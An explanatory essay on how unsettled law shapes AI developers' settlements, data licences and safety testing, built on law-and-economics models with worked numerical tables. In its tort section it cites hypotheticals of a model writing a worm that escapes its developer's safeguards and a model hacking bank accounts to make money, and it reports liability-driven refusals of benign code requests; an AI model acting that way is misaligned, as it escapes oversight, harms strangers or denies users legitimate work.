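# How legal uncertainty shapes AI developers' settlements, data licences and safety commitments

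## How unsettled law affects a bargain

Legal uncertainty is doubt among informed lawyers about what the law requires or what a court would decide. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, face considerable legal uncertainty. Lawyers disagree about whether these companies may train models on copyrighted works without permission, when they must pay for harm that a model causes, and which of their published safety promises a court would enforce. The companies must act before these questions are settled. They buy data licences, which are contracts under which they pay to use content to train or run their models. They settle some lawsuits and fight others, and they publish promises about how they will test and restrain what they build.

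There are three common views of how legal uncertainty affects these decisions. The first is that it makes developers more careful, because a company that doesn't know exactly what the law forbids will avoid anything that might be illegal. The second is that it discourages safety work, because a company may fear that a candid test report or a firm promise will become evidence against it. The third is that it has little effect on how careful developers are overall and mostly changes who gets the better terms. All three draw on older theory about how people bargain when they could go to court instead.

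### The shadow of the law

The phrase "bargaining in the shadow of the law" comes from Mnookin and Kornhauser's 1979 article of the same name, which is about divorce. They observed that probably fewer than one in ten divorces involved a dispute that a judge had to resolve. In the rest, the couple had already agreed on terms and the judge approved them, and in Connecticut these uncontested hearings took four minutes on average. Family law therefore mattered mainly through its effect on private talks, in which each spouse negotiated based on what a court would probably order if the talks failed.

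Most other lawsuits also end without a trial. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, puts the share in the US at about 90 percent in state courts and over 99 percent in federal courts. These figures are only a rough guide to how often people settle. They include cases that plaintiffs drop or judges dismiss, which makes settlement look more common than it is, but they leave out the many disputes that settle before anyone files a suit.

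A legal rule affects a negotiation because it fixes what each side gets if the talks fail. Mnookin and Kornhauser called this an endowment of "bargaining chips". If the law gave every mother custody of the children and every father two weekends a month, neither parent would accept a deal that left them worse off than that arrangement. They could still agree to something quite different from the court's order. A father who badly wanted more time with the children could offer money for it, and a mother who found full custody burdensome might accept less money if he took the children more often.

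The same reasoning applies to a publisher and an AI developer. Their settlement can include terms that a court would be unlikely to order, such as continuing access to an archive or a link to the publisher's site in the model's answers, because the two companies value those things differently. A change in the law may also affect terms other than the one it directly concerns. When courts moved away from the preference for mothers in custody cases, Mnookin and Kornhauser expected fathers as a group to gain bargaining power, which some would use to pay less alimony or child support rather than to get more time with their children. A ruling in favour of publishers could likewise change the price, length or scope of data licences without changing their number.

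Mnookin and Kornhauser listed five influences on the outcome of such talks: what each side wants, what the court would order, how uncertain that order is (together with each side's attitude to risk), how much the process costs, and how much the parties bluff and threaten. They acknowledged that no theory of bargaining then available could predict how a given rule would change the deals people made. How much the law influences bargaining is also debated. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a later study that drew on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, hypothesised that the law's influence depends on how the claimant frames the claim, how lawyers take part and whether the claimant uses informational networks. Mnookin and Kornhauser's theory probably fits large companies more easily than divorcing couples, because companies have lawyers at every stage and much of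 what they divide is money.

### When a settlement is possible

Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (2003) sets out the standard model of how doubt affects a bargain. Let W be the stake, the sum the court will award if the claimant wins. Let pC be the claimant's estimate of its chance of winning, and pD the defendant's estimate of that same chance. Let kC and kD be what each side would spend on a trial. Assume for now that each side pays its own costs and is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome.

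The claimant will take no less than it expects to net from a trial:

claimant's minimum = pC × W − kC

The defendant will pay no more than it expects a trial to cost:

defendant's maximum = pD × W + kD

The settlement range is the set of sums between these two figures, all of which both sides prefer to a trial. It exists only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum. Rearranging the terms gives the settlement condition:

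(pC − pD) × W ≤ kC + kD

The gap between the two sides' estimates, multiplied by the stake, must be no larger than their combined trial costs. For example, if the stake is $100 million and a trial would cost each side $5 million, the gap can be at most 10 percentage points.

| Claimant's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Claimant's minimum | Defendant's maximum | Settlement range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
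| 50% | 50% | $45m | $55m | $45m to $55m |
| 10% | 10% | $5m | $15m | $5m to $15m |
| 60% | 40% | $55m | $45m | none |
| 40% | 60% | $35m | $65m | $35m to $65m |

In the first row neither side has any idea who will win, but the case can still settle. The settlement range is as wide as in the second row, where both sides think the claimant will very probably lose. Shared doubt changes the price of a settlement but not the width of the range. Disagreement blocks settlement, as in the third row, where each side thinks it has the better case. Shavell stresses that a claimant's confidence does not by itself prevent settlement, because a defendant who agrees that the claimant is likely to win will offer more. Trials happen when the claimant is more confident than the defendant thinks is warranted.

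The condition also shows how far the two sides can disagree and still settle. With a $100 million stake and $10 million of combined costs, their estimates can differ by up to ten percentage points. If the stake were $1 billion and the costs stayed the same, a gap of more than one point would prevent a deal. Trial costs usually rise with the stake, so the real effect is weaker, and Mnookin and Kornhauser noted that economists disagreed about whether bigger disputes go to trial more often. Still, a small difference of legal opinion can prevent a settlement when the stake is very large relative to trial costs.

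Some claims are too weak or too small to produce any payment. If the claimant in the example thought its chance of winning was 4 percent, a trial would bring in $4 million on average and cost $5 million. The defendant could then refuse to pay anything, knowing that a sensible claimant would not go to court. Doubt about the law can make a small claim not worth pursuing even when the claimant has a fair chance of winning. Daughety and Reinganum (2014), in *Settlement and Trial*, explain that when claimants combine their cases, for instance in a class action, the cost per claimant falls, and suits that were not worth bringing alone become worth bringing together. A defendant may try to break up such a group by settling with enough members that the rest can no longer afford to continue.

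Even when there is a range of settlements that both sides would prefer to a trial, they may not reach a deal, because they still have to agree on one. Mnookin and Kornhauser compared this process to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and occasionally neither does. In 1982 Robert Cooter, Stephen Marks and Robert Mnookin turned this idea into a formal model, in which each side chooses how hard to press without knowing how hard the other will press. A tougher demand brings a larger share if the opponent gives way but makes a trial more likely if the opponent does not, so some cases reach court although both sides would have done better to settle.

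### Risk aversion and private information

Shared doubt begins to matter because real litigants care about more than averages. A risk-averse party will give something up to avoid a gamble. Suppose that in the example both sides put the claimant's chance of winning at 50 percent, but the claimant would give up $10 million to avoid the risk of getting nothing, and the defendant would pay an extra $3 million to avoid the risk of losing $100 million. The claimant's minimum drops from $45 million to $35 million, and the defendant's maximum rises from $55 million to $58 million. A deal is now easier to reach but probably worse for the claimant, since the midpoint of the range has fallen from $50 million to $46.5 million. If the court were certain to award $50 million, there would be no gamble to avoid and the claimant would not have this disadvantage.

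Mnookin and Kornhauser compared two child custody rules, one that splits the child's time equally and a vague "best interests of the child" standard under which each parent has an even chance of winning custody. The average outcome is much the same, but a parent who dreads losing the child will accept less under the vague standard than under the clear rule. They thought it ironic and tragic that this was often the parent one would want to protect. They added that vague standards raise the cost of negotiating, because people need a lawyer to learn how strong their bargaining position is, and that a wide spread of possible outcomes favours the more skilful negotiator. If both sides enjoy a gamble, however, there may be no settlement they would both accept, and the case will probably go to trial.

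Private information can prevent settlement even when both sides are sensible. Daughety and Reinganum describe a 1984 model by Lucian Bebchuk in which the defendant knows how likely it is to lose and the claimant does not. In a simple version with the same figures as before, half of all defendants have a 30 percent chance of losing and half have a 70 percent chance, and the claimant cannot tell which kind it faces. The first kind will pay up to $35 million and the second up to $75 million. If the claimant asks for $35 million, everyone accepts. If it asks for $75 million, the second kind pays and the first kind goes to trial, where the claimant nets $25 million on average. The higher demand brings in $50 million on average, so the claimant makes it, and half the cases go to trial. All of them could have settled if the claimant had known which kind of defendant it faced.

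The claimant can also be the one with private information. In a 1986 model by Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde, only the claimant knows how much harm it suffered. The defendant has to reject large demands more often than small ones, since otherwise every claimant would exaggerate, so people with large, honest claims end up in court more often than people with small ones. Some evidence suggests that litigants behave roughly as these models predict. Daughety and Reinganum's *Settlement* cites a 1991 study by Farber and White, which used a hospital's records and found that differences in what the parties knew influenced how many cases settled and how fast.

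Unclear law does not easily explain why disputes go to trial, because statutes and judgments are public. If a publisher and an AI developer read the same unclear precedents, they should end up with much the same doubt, and shared doubt gives them no reason to go to court. Daughety and Reinganum argue further that two rational parties who know their estimates conflict should revise them, and that if they have the same information the disagreement should disappear.

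Experiments have found that people tend to read an ambiguous case in their own favour, so the two sides of a dispute often disagree about who would win. Daughety and Reinganum report a model by Oren Bar-Gill in which optimism persists among lawyers and clients because a side that sincerely overrates its case is harder to push into a worse deal. Where the law is clear, both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning close to 0 or 100 percent, and optimism has little room to separate their estimates. Unclear law leaves more room for disagreement, and so can prevent a settlement indirectly.

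### Doubt about the rule, the facts, detection and the penalty

Lawyers use the word "uncertainty" for several things, and each affects a bargain differently. Doubt about the rule concerns what the law requires, such as whether training a model on a copyrighted book is lawful. Doubt about the facts concerns what happened, such as which books the developer copied or whether a model's answer caused an injury. Doubt about detection concerns whether anyone will find out and bring a claim. Doubt about the penalty concerns how much a court would award.

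Uncertainty about the facts and uncertainty about the law both affect estimates of the claimant's chance of winning, but they are reduced in different ways. In US litigation each side can compel the other to hand over evidence before trial, a process called discovery. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Joel Sobel in which discovery always makes a trial less likely, and always leaves the claimant better off and the defendant worse off. Discovery works by removing private information, so it can show how a developer obtained its training data but not how a court will interpret the law. The parties need a ruling for that, though it may not have to be a final judgment. In a model by Jeitschko and Kim, a judge's early decision on whether to order the defendant to stop (a preliminary injunction) makes settlement more likely overall when the parties learn something about the merits from it.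 The chance of settlement rises if the judge refuses the order and falls if the judge grants it.

For a company with many lawsuits, doubt about the rule also carries a different risk from doubt about the facts. Facts vary from case to case, so a company facing a hundred separate factual disputes can expect to win some and lose some, but one ruling on a legal question can decide all hundred. A large company is therefore less able to absorb this risk than its size suggests. Unlike a divorcing couple, it also has a reason to care about precedent, meaning a ruling that binds or guides courts in later cases.

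Disagreement about the size of the penalty can block a deal, just as disagreement about who will win can. Suppose both sides in the example agree that the claimant has a 50 percent chance of winning, but the claimant expects an award of $140 million and the defendant expects $100 million. The claimant will take no less than $65 million and the defendant will pay no more than $55 million, so they cannot settle.

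Doubt about whether a company will be caught matters earlier than the other doubts, when the company is deciding how to behave. If it expects to pay $50 million when caught, and thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught, its expected cost is $5 million. Once the parties are negotiating, the claimant has already found something to complain of, so this doubt no longer affects the bargain over that claim.

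### Who pays for harm

The price of a settlement thus affects conduct. Shavell's 2026 article illustrates this with a victim who is certain to win $100,000 at trial. Preparing the case costs the victim $45,000, and a trial would cost the victim another $60,000 and the defendant $65,000. Once the victim has prepared the case, any settlement between $40,000 and $165,000 suits both sides. If they would settle at $90,000, the victim has good reason to prepare the case, and people who might cause such harm know they will pay $90,000 if they do. If the law allowed only trials, the victim would have to spend $45,000 to gain $40,000 and would not bother, so the careless would pay nothing. But $90,000 is also well below the $165,000 that the defendant would have lost in a trial. Settlement can therefore strengthen the incentive to take care, by making suits worth bringing, or weaken it, by reducing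 what defendants lose. A developer's conduct depends on the sum it expects to pay in a settlement, which may be far from what a court would award.

In Shavell's example the defendant pays whenever it causes harm, however careful it was, a rule known as strict liability. Under the more common rule of negligence, a defendant pays only if it took less than the standard of care, the level of precaution that a court requires. The main question for a developer under negligence is how much testing and monitoring a court would think reasonable, and for a new technology there are few earlier cases to consult. Under strict liability that question does not arise, and the uncertainty is instead about whether the model caused the harm and how large the harm was. Shavell's 2003 work suggests that strict liability also produces more suits, because a victim does not have to show that the defendant was at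 fault.

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products. In the United States it mixes strict liability and negligence. A maker is usually strictly liable if an item was faulty when it left the factory, but when the complaint concerns the design or the warnings, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, which is close to a negligence test. It is unclear how far this law applies to AI models, since it developed around physical goods and courts have often treated information and services differently. Shavell points out that even without liability, a firm has reasons to protect its own customers, because they may stop buying, but no such financial reason to protect strangers, such as people who live near a factory that might explode. This distinction matters for AI because the harm may fall on someone with no connection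 to the developer.

### Where the law is unsettled for frontier developers

Several bodies of law leave developers in doubt at the same time:

- Copyright. In the United States the central question is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without a licence. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Because the factors have no fixed weights, informed lawyers can apply them to the same facts and reach opposite answers.
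- Liability for harm. Here the doubt covers whether negligence or product liability applies, what the standard of care is, and how to trace an injury to a model when a user or another company also had a hand in it.
- Safety statutes. Laws aimed specifically at frontier AI are recent, and courts have had little opportunity to interpret them. Some of their duties turn on a developer's own safety framework, the published document in which it states which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk.
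- Antitrust. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and it is unclear how far developers may go in agreeing with one another to slow down, share information or refuse to release a dangerous model.
- Executive powers. Governments can put pressure on developers through existing powers over exports, procurement and national security, and the limits of those powers over AI models are in dispute.

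## The view that unclear liability makes developers more careful

On this view, a developer that cannot tell how much testing a court will call reasonable can protect itself by testing more than it thinks the law requires, just as a driver unsure whether the speed limit is 50 or 60 has good reason to stay at 50. The argument holds even for a risk-neutral company that cares only about profit. Under the usual negligence rule, a company that falls slightly short of the standard of care pays for all the harm it causes, while one that just meets the standard pays nothing. A company unsure of the standard can therefore save a lot of money by taking a little extra precaution.

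### How doubt changes the choice of precaution

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, turned this reasoning into a formal model. They assumed that a firm chooses how much risk to impose on others before it learns how strict the court will be. More precaution then makes harm less likely, and makes a court less likely to find the firm at fault if harm happens anyway. Uncertainty weakens the incentive to prevent harm, because the firm might not have to pay for it. But uncertainty also gives the firm a reason to go beyond its best guess at the standard, since each further step makes a finding of fault less likely.

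Suppose an accident would cost 100, and a developer can choose between three levels of testing. No extra testing costs 0 and leaves a 20 percent chance of an accident, moderate testing costs 5 and leaves a 10 percent chance, and heavy testing costs 9 and leaves an 8 percent chance. Adding the cost of testing to the average harm gives totals of 20, 15 and 17, so moderate testing is the efficient choice. The last three columns of the table show what the developer expects to pay in total for testing and damages under three states of the law.

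| Testing | Cost | Chance of accident | Total cost to society | Courts require moderate testing | Courts require moderate or heavy testing, with equal chance | Courts find fault in 25%, 20% or 15% of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% | 20 | 20 | 20 | **5** |
| Moderate | 5 | 10% | 15 | **5** | 10 | 7 |
| Heavy | 9 | 8% | 17 | 9 | **9** | 10.2 |

If everyone knows that courts require moderate testing, the developer does that much. It pays 5 and owes no damages. Skipping the tests would cost it 20 on average, and heavy testing would cost 9 with no legal benefit.

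If courts are equally likely to require moderate or heavy testing, a developer that chooses moderate testing spends 5 on it and has an even chance of paying for an average harm of 10. Its expected cost is therefore 10. Heavy testing costs 9 and meets either standard, so the developer chooses it. Spending the extra 4 reduces the average harm by only 2, but saves the developer 5 in expected damages. This is over-compliance, which means taking more precaution than would minimise the total cost of harm and precaution.

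The last column shows much wider doubt. Courts may disagree about whether a developer owes the victim anything, or victims may often be unable to prove their case. Courts find fault in 25 percent of accidents after no testing, 20 percent after moderate testing and 15 percent after heavy testing. The developer now expects to pay a total of 5, 7 or 10.2 for testing and damages, so it under-complies by doing no testing. Moderate testing would cost 5 and prevent 10 of harm on average, but it would save the developer only 3 in damages.

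Calfee and Craswell derived a general condition for which of these outcomes to expect. Let q be the chance that a court would find the firm at fault for an accident, and H the average harm that the firm causes. Take a firm at the efficient level of precaution and consider one more small step. The firm will over-comply if

(fall in q) × H > (1 − q) × (fall in H)

and under-comply if the left side is smaller. The left side is what the firm gains by being less likely to pay for the whole harm. The right side is the harm that the extra step would prevent but that the firm would not have paid for. Over-compliance is therefore most likely when one more precaution would greatly improve the firm's position in court, and when a lot of expected harm remains even at the efficient level. Frontier AI could fit both conditions. A developer that skips a test its rivals all run looks bad in front of a jury,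 and even careful developers may leave a small chance of a very large accident.

Calfee and Craswell found that firms may over-comply even when courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient and the standard is right on average. The usual advice for offences that often go unpunished, which is to divide the penalty by the chance of punishment, also fails in this model. In the last column of the table, a developer that does moderate testing has a one in five chance of being found at fault, so the usual advice would be to multiply damages by five. The developer would then expect to pay 15 with either moderate or heavy testing. Doubling the damages would be enough to make moderate testing its cheapest choice. In the column where courts may require moderate or heavy testing, the right correction is to reduce damages. Cutting them by a quarter would lower the cost of moderate testing to 8.75,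 less than the cost of heavy testing.

Over-compliance also depends on how courts calculate damages. In the table, a firm at fault pays for the whole accident, but courts sometimes make it pay only for the extra harm its shortfall caused. Under that rule, a developer that did moderate testing when the court required heavy testing would owe 2 on average instead of 10. Its expected costs when courts may require either level would be 11 for no testing, 6 for moderate testing and 9 for heavy testing, so it would choose moderate testing. Calfee and Craswell proved that under this rule doubt can cause under-compliance but never over-compliance. They noted that courts sometimes make a negligent firm pay for all the resulting accidents when nobody can tell which ones proper care would have prevented.

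### When firms differ

Calfee and Craswell assumed that all firms have the same costs and gains, so legal uncertainty could only push firms away from the right level of precaution. Later authors dropped that assumption and found that uncertainty can sometimes improve on a clear rule.

Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, studied yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to sign an exclusive-dealing contract. EU competition law exempts many of these contracts if the companies' market shares are below 30 percent, but it is hard to predict how the European Commission will measure a company's share. If the measurement were certain, companies just under 30 percent would sign however little they gained, and companies just over it would refrain however much they stood to gain. Because it is uncertain, a company at 25 percent risks a penalty and signs only if the contract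 is worth that risk. A company at 35 percent might escape a penalty and signs if its gain is large enough. Lang showed that this sorting raises welfare if the authority has set the threshold at the best level.

A developer deciding whether to release a model that might be too dangerous would face a similar choice. If it were unsure about its liability, it would hold back a model that added little to its business and release one that would earn a great deal. That outcome is good only if profit is a fair guide to the benefit for everyone else. In a race between developers, much of the profit may come from reaching customers before a rival does, which is worth much less to the public. Lang's result also requires a well-placed threshold, and courts have not yet decided where the threshold lies for most of the risks that frontier models pose.

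*Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2026) considers firms whose precaution costs differ. Courts generally apply a single standard, based on what would be reasonable for an average person or firm. When firms know that standard, almost all of them do exactly what it requires. Firms with low costs have no reason to do more, and firms with high costs do more than is worthwhile. In a numerical example from the earlier working paper (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024), only firms whose costs are more than four times the average ignore the standard, and they make up fewer than 5 percent of firms.

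When the legal standard of care is uncertain, firms choose different levels of precaution. No firm can be sure it has done enough, so each weighs a little more precaution against its own costs, and firms with low costs go further. Firms also guess at the standard from their own costs, so a firm that finds precaution cheap tends to assume that others do too and expects courts to demand a lot. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci conclude that uncertainty gives worse incentives to firms with moderate costs and better ones to firms nearer the extremes, so the overall effect depends on how many firms are of each kind. In their working paper, they make an exception for firms with the very highest costs. Under a known standard, these firms would ignore it, pay for all the harm they cause and therefore choose the right level of care, but uncertainty gives them a chance of not paying.

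In their example, the total cost of accidents and precaution first rises as doubt about the legal standard grows from zero, because firms over-comply. It then falls almost to the lowest level possible, and finally climbs above its starting point as the incentive to take care fades. With the same figures, the average firm takes too much care when the standard deviation of its guess at the standard is below about 80 percent of the standard, and too little care above that.

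These results can be applied to AI developers only with some caution. A company with a large safety staff can run another round of testing at little cost and may expect a court to demand it, while a newer company with a small safety staff may expect courts to demand less. This difference would be efficient if testing really cost the newer company more, but harmful if that company was in a hurry and had come to think of its haste as normal.

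### An experiment with uncertain fines

In all these models, firms respond only to average costs. Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, tested whether people also dislike uncertainty itself. They had 44 undergraduates at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem play 27 rounds each. In each round, a student could keep 40 shekels (about $8) or take another 30 and risk "being caught" and paying a fine. The fines ranged from 35 to 70 shekels, and the chance of paying one from 5 to 60 percent. At the end, a computer picked two rounds at random, and students received or lost real money based on their choices in those rounds. Taking the extra money was always the better bet on average, by 7.5, 15 or 24 shekels.

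In some rounds the students knew the exact fine and the exact odds, for example a 30 percent chance of paying 50 shekels. In others a coin toss would decide between two values, such as a 20 or a 40 percent chance. In the rest the students knew the two possible values but not how likely each one was. The average fine and the average chance of detection were the same in all three versions.

Students who knew exactly what the fine and the odds of being caught were took the extra money 75 times out of 132. When a coin toss would decide both, they took it 44 times, and when they did not know how likely the different values were, they took it 31 times. When the fine was fixed and only the odds were uncertain, they took it 60 times with a coin toss and 52 times with unknown likelihoods, still fewer than 75. Standard theory has difficulty explaining this drop, because an even chance of facing 20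 or 40 percent odds is the same gamble as 30 percent odds. One of the three researchers had predicted that people would prefer uncertain penalties. The gap between exact knowledge and either form of uncertainty was statistically strong, but the gap between the coin toss and unknown likelihoods was only marginally significant.

The experiment best supports the part of the view that concerns the size of awards, because the students knew which choice was forbidden and were unsure only about the consequences. A developer is often unsure whether its conduct is wrongful at all. Baker and colleagues suggested that making jury awards more predictable could weaken deterrence even if the average award stayed the same. If executives react as the students did, an unpredictable award from an American jury would deter a developer more than a fixed one of the same average size. But the students were playing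 for a few dollars, and the researchers cautioned against assuming that people treat large risks in the same way. A company with a legal department may also be better than a student at calculating the average outcome.

### The case for tort law in frontier AI

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation, and negligence is its most general rule. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that negligence already covers frontier developers, since everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The paper describes three cases in which a developer could plausibly be liable. In the first, a model being tested writes a computer worm that escapes the company's safeguards and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts.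 In the third, a company releases a model without checking how criminals might use it, and someone uses it to write a worm.

Supporters of this liability give several reasons for it. It applies now, while legislatures are still arguing about regulation. Courts can judge each accident in light of what people knew at the time, which suits a technology that changes faster than regulators can update their rules. Companies would also find it harder to influence courts in many states than one agency. Courts usually treat obeying a regulation as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, so a developer has a reason to do more than the regulation requires.

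Industry custom has a similar effect. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. If one developer adopts a useful safeguard and others follow, any company without it becomes easier to sue. This pressure works even when the exact standard of care is unclear, and a cautious developer might adopt the safeguard early in case it becomes the norm.

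Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the fullest argument for negligence as the main form of liability. He points out that negligence covers harm from models that a company uses only internally, models stolen because of the company's poor security, and models whose weights the company publishes. Product liability may miss these cases because it depends on a commercial sale or distribution. He adds that under a negligence rule, a company's general counsel can tell its leadership that meeting or exceeding best practice gives some protection against ruinous damages. The same incentive drives over-compliance in Calfee and Craswell's model.

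In an early lawsuit, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, claims that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release GPT-4o sooner. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed. Ramakrishnan reports that developers sued over their models' dangerous behaviour have generally said that they took reasonable precautions. He found none that argued the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A company that expects to argue that it took reasonable precautions has a reason to test a model before releasing it.

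These authors defend liability, not unclear law. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that legislatures could reduce the uncertainty by spelling out what precautions reasonable care requires and when a developer is liable for a stranger's misuse of its model. If they had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation. Ramakrishnan values the breadth of the negligence standard because it can reach harms that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. But if a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, he wants courts to let the jury find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. Otherwise, he argues, expense and legal uncertainty reduce what victims can get in a settlement and may stop some of them from suing. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that direct regulation of AI might be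 premature, but by 2026 he thought it was urgent because dangerous capabilities were starting to appear.

The law professor Gabriel Weil, who wrote "Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance", gives tort law a larger role than either of these works. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil would hold developers strictly liable for the harm their models cause. Developers would then have no reason to over-comply, because there would be no standard of care to be unsure about. Weil's proposal would therefore remove the doubt on which Calfee and Craswell's result depends.

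The argument that unclear law itself makes developers more careful rests mainly on general theory, which suggests that the effect will vary with the type of harm. Ramakrishnan expects few courts to dismiss a claim that a company's own model encouraged a child to harm himself, and in 2025 a federal court in Florida declined to dismiss one against the chatbot company Character Technologies. The doubt in such cases is mostly about how much care is enough, and firms tend to over-comply when that is unclear. When a criminal misuses a model, courts may rule that the developer is not responsible for what somebody else did, as some have done for gun manufacturers, and states may disagree. That doubt is closer to the situation in the last column of the table, where the developer does no extra testing. Unclear law might therefore make developers more careful about how chatbots treat their users, but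 not about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### When the argument breaks down

Unclear liability can make developers more careful only if they expect to pay for the harm they cause, victims can trace that harm to them, and courts can tell good precautions from bad ones.

The first condition fails for the largest accidents, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. In the example, a developer with only 20 to lose would expect to pay at most 4 in damages, so it would not spend 5 on moderate testing even if the standard were perfectly clear. In Calfee and Craswell's model, a large remaining risk is one factor that makes over-compliance likely, but much of that effect disappears when the damages would exceed what the company can pay.

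Tracing harm to a model can be difficult. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, or which company's model it was. If users reach a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can keep records of what they did with it. If the developer publishes the weights, victims will often struggle to show that a criminal used that particular model. Ramakrishnan concludes that the need to prove causation gives developers a reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier method of release. Calfee and Craswell assumed that more precaution always makes a finding of liability less likely, but the precaution of keeping a model on the developer's own servers can make one more likely. Under a negligence rule, the developer must also consider that a jury might think it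 careless to have published the weights, but that helps only victims who can trace the harm to the model.

Even a victim who can identify the model has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. If the developer should have run more tests, for example, the victim must show that those tests would have prevented the injury. Weil argues that this may be hard to prove because nobody can trace the relevant steps inside the model. If courts insist on such proof, a developer pays only for accidents that proper care would have prevented, so on average it pays only for the extra harm its carelessness causes. Uncertainty about the standard of care could then lead developers to take less care than the standard requires, but never more.

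Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In cases about missing warnings, many courts presume that the victim would have followed a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 federal appeals case, Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Whether unclear law makes developers over-comply may depend on how willing courts are to extend this reasoning to AI.

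Courts also need to recognise good precautions. If they found developers at fault in 40 percent of accidents regardless of how much they had tested, the developer in the example would expect to pay 8 with no testing, 9 with moderate testing and 12.2 with heavy testing, so it would do none. Real courts will do better, but they depend on expert witnesses, and Ramakrishnan doubts that victims will easily find independent ones. Former employees of the leading developers founded many of the organisations that test frontier models, and may still own shares in those developers. These organisations also need the developers' permission to examine the models. Courts can use industry practice as a guide instead, but then the standard will be only as high as the industry has set it.

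Weil raises a more basic problem. A court applying negligence looks for a precaution that the developer should have taken and did not, but there may be none if a model causes harm that current science cannot predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court said a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He expects juries to have little sympathy for a company that released a dangerous model and then said nobody could have made it safer.

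The effect of unclear liability depends on how much doubt the developer feels. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release models may be those that judge their own models safest, however irrationally. A company that is sure its model is safe will not take extra precautions in case a court is strict, so unclear law may do least to restrain the developers that most need restraining. Courts may also take years or even decades to rule on a claim, which makes it easier for a confident company to discount their judgments.

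Over-compliance can also do little for safety. Ramakrishnan describes a user who asks a model for code that could be put to malicious use, but who probably has an innocent purpose. A developer worried about liability has a reason to make the model refuse. He raises this mainly as an objection to strict liability, but accepts that it applies to some extent under negligence too. A refusal protects the developer from a lawsuit whether or not it prevents any harm, and the user goes without the code. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly note that companies may work to reduce their exposure to liability rather than the risk itself.

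## The view that unclear liability discourages safety work

Critics of unclear liability see needless refusals as a typical result of it. They argue that doubt about the law costs a company money without making clear which precautions it should take, and that a company that searches hard for dangers in its own models may be collecting evidence for future plaintiffs. On this view, developers would do more for safety under a clear rule, even a strict one.

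### What doubt costs a firm

Calfee and Craswell studied how uncertainty changes the care a firm takes. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, studied whether uncertainty leaves the firm better or worse off. (Scott Baker is not the Baker of the experiment with fines.) In their model, uncertainty about the rule can cost even a risk-neutral firm money, because of how regulators and claimants choose their targets.

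Enforcers cannot pursue every violation, so they tend to concentrate on the worst ones, which are easier to prove and often bring in more money. Baker and Raskolnikov call this targeted enforcement, and they count private plaintiffs and their lawyers among the enforcers. In an example from their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a securities regulator is more likely to act against a firm that illegally overstates its earnings by 30 percent than against one that overstates them by 10 percent.

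Suppose that a developer's testing is scored from 0 to 100 and that each point costs 0.6. A developer that falls short of what the court requires risks paying damages of 100, and its percentage chance of paying equals the shortfall, so a developer 20 points short has a 20 percent chance. A developer that exceeds the requirement pays no damages but gains nothing from the extra testing. The table shows the developer's expected total cost of testing and damages.

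| Testing score | Courts require 60 | Courts require 40 or 80, with equal chance | Courts require 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 44 | **44** | 54 |
| 60 | **36** | 46 | 46 |
| 70 | 42 | 47 | **42** |
| 80 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

If everyone knows that courts require a score of 60, the developer scores exactly 60 and pays 36. If courts are equally likely to require 40 or 80, the average requirement is still 60, but a score of 60 now costs the developer 46 on average. Half the time it has done 20 points more than it needed to, for no benefit, and half the time it is 20 points short. Cutting its testing to 40 lowers the average cost to 44, which is still 8 more than under the clear rule.

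The last column shows why a company might welcome a stricter rule. A clear requirement of 70 costs the developer 42, compared with 44 when it has to guess the requirement. It would accept any clear requirement up to 73, even though the unclear requirement averages 60. With the requirement at 70, it would also raise its testing from 40 to 70, so both the company and the people its models might harm would be better off.

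Baker and Raskolnikov proved the general result. Let x be the firm's precaution, c(x) its cost, a the level that the enforcer turns out to require, and S the penalty. The firm's expected cost is

c(x) + S × (average amount by which x falls short of a)

When the possible values of *a* are more spread out around the same average, the average shortfall grows. Taking slightly more or less precaution recovers only part of the firm's loss. The formula is the same if enforcers pursue every violation but the penalty grows with the shortfall, as it does when courts add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. Doubt about the facts has much the same effect as doubt about the rule, so a firm that knows exactly what the law requires still loses if the regulator measures its conduct with random error.

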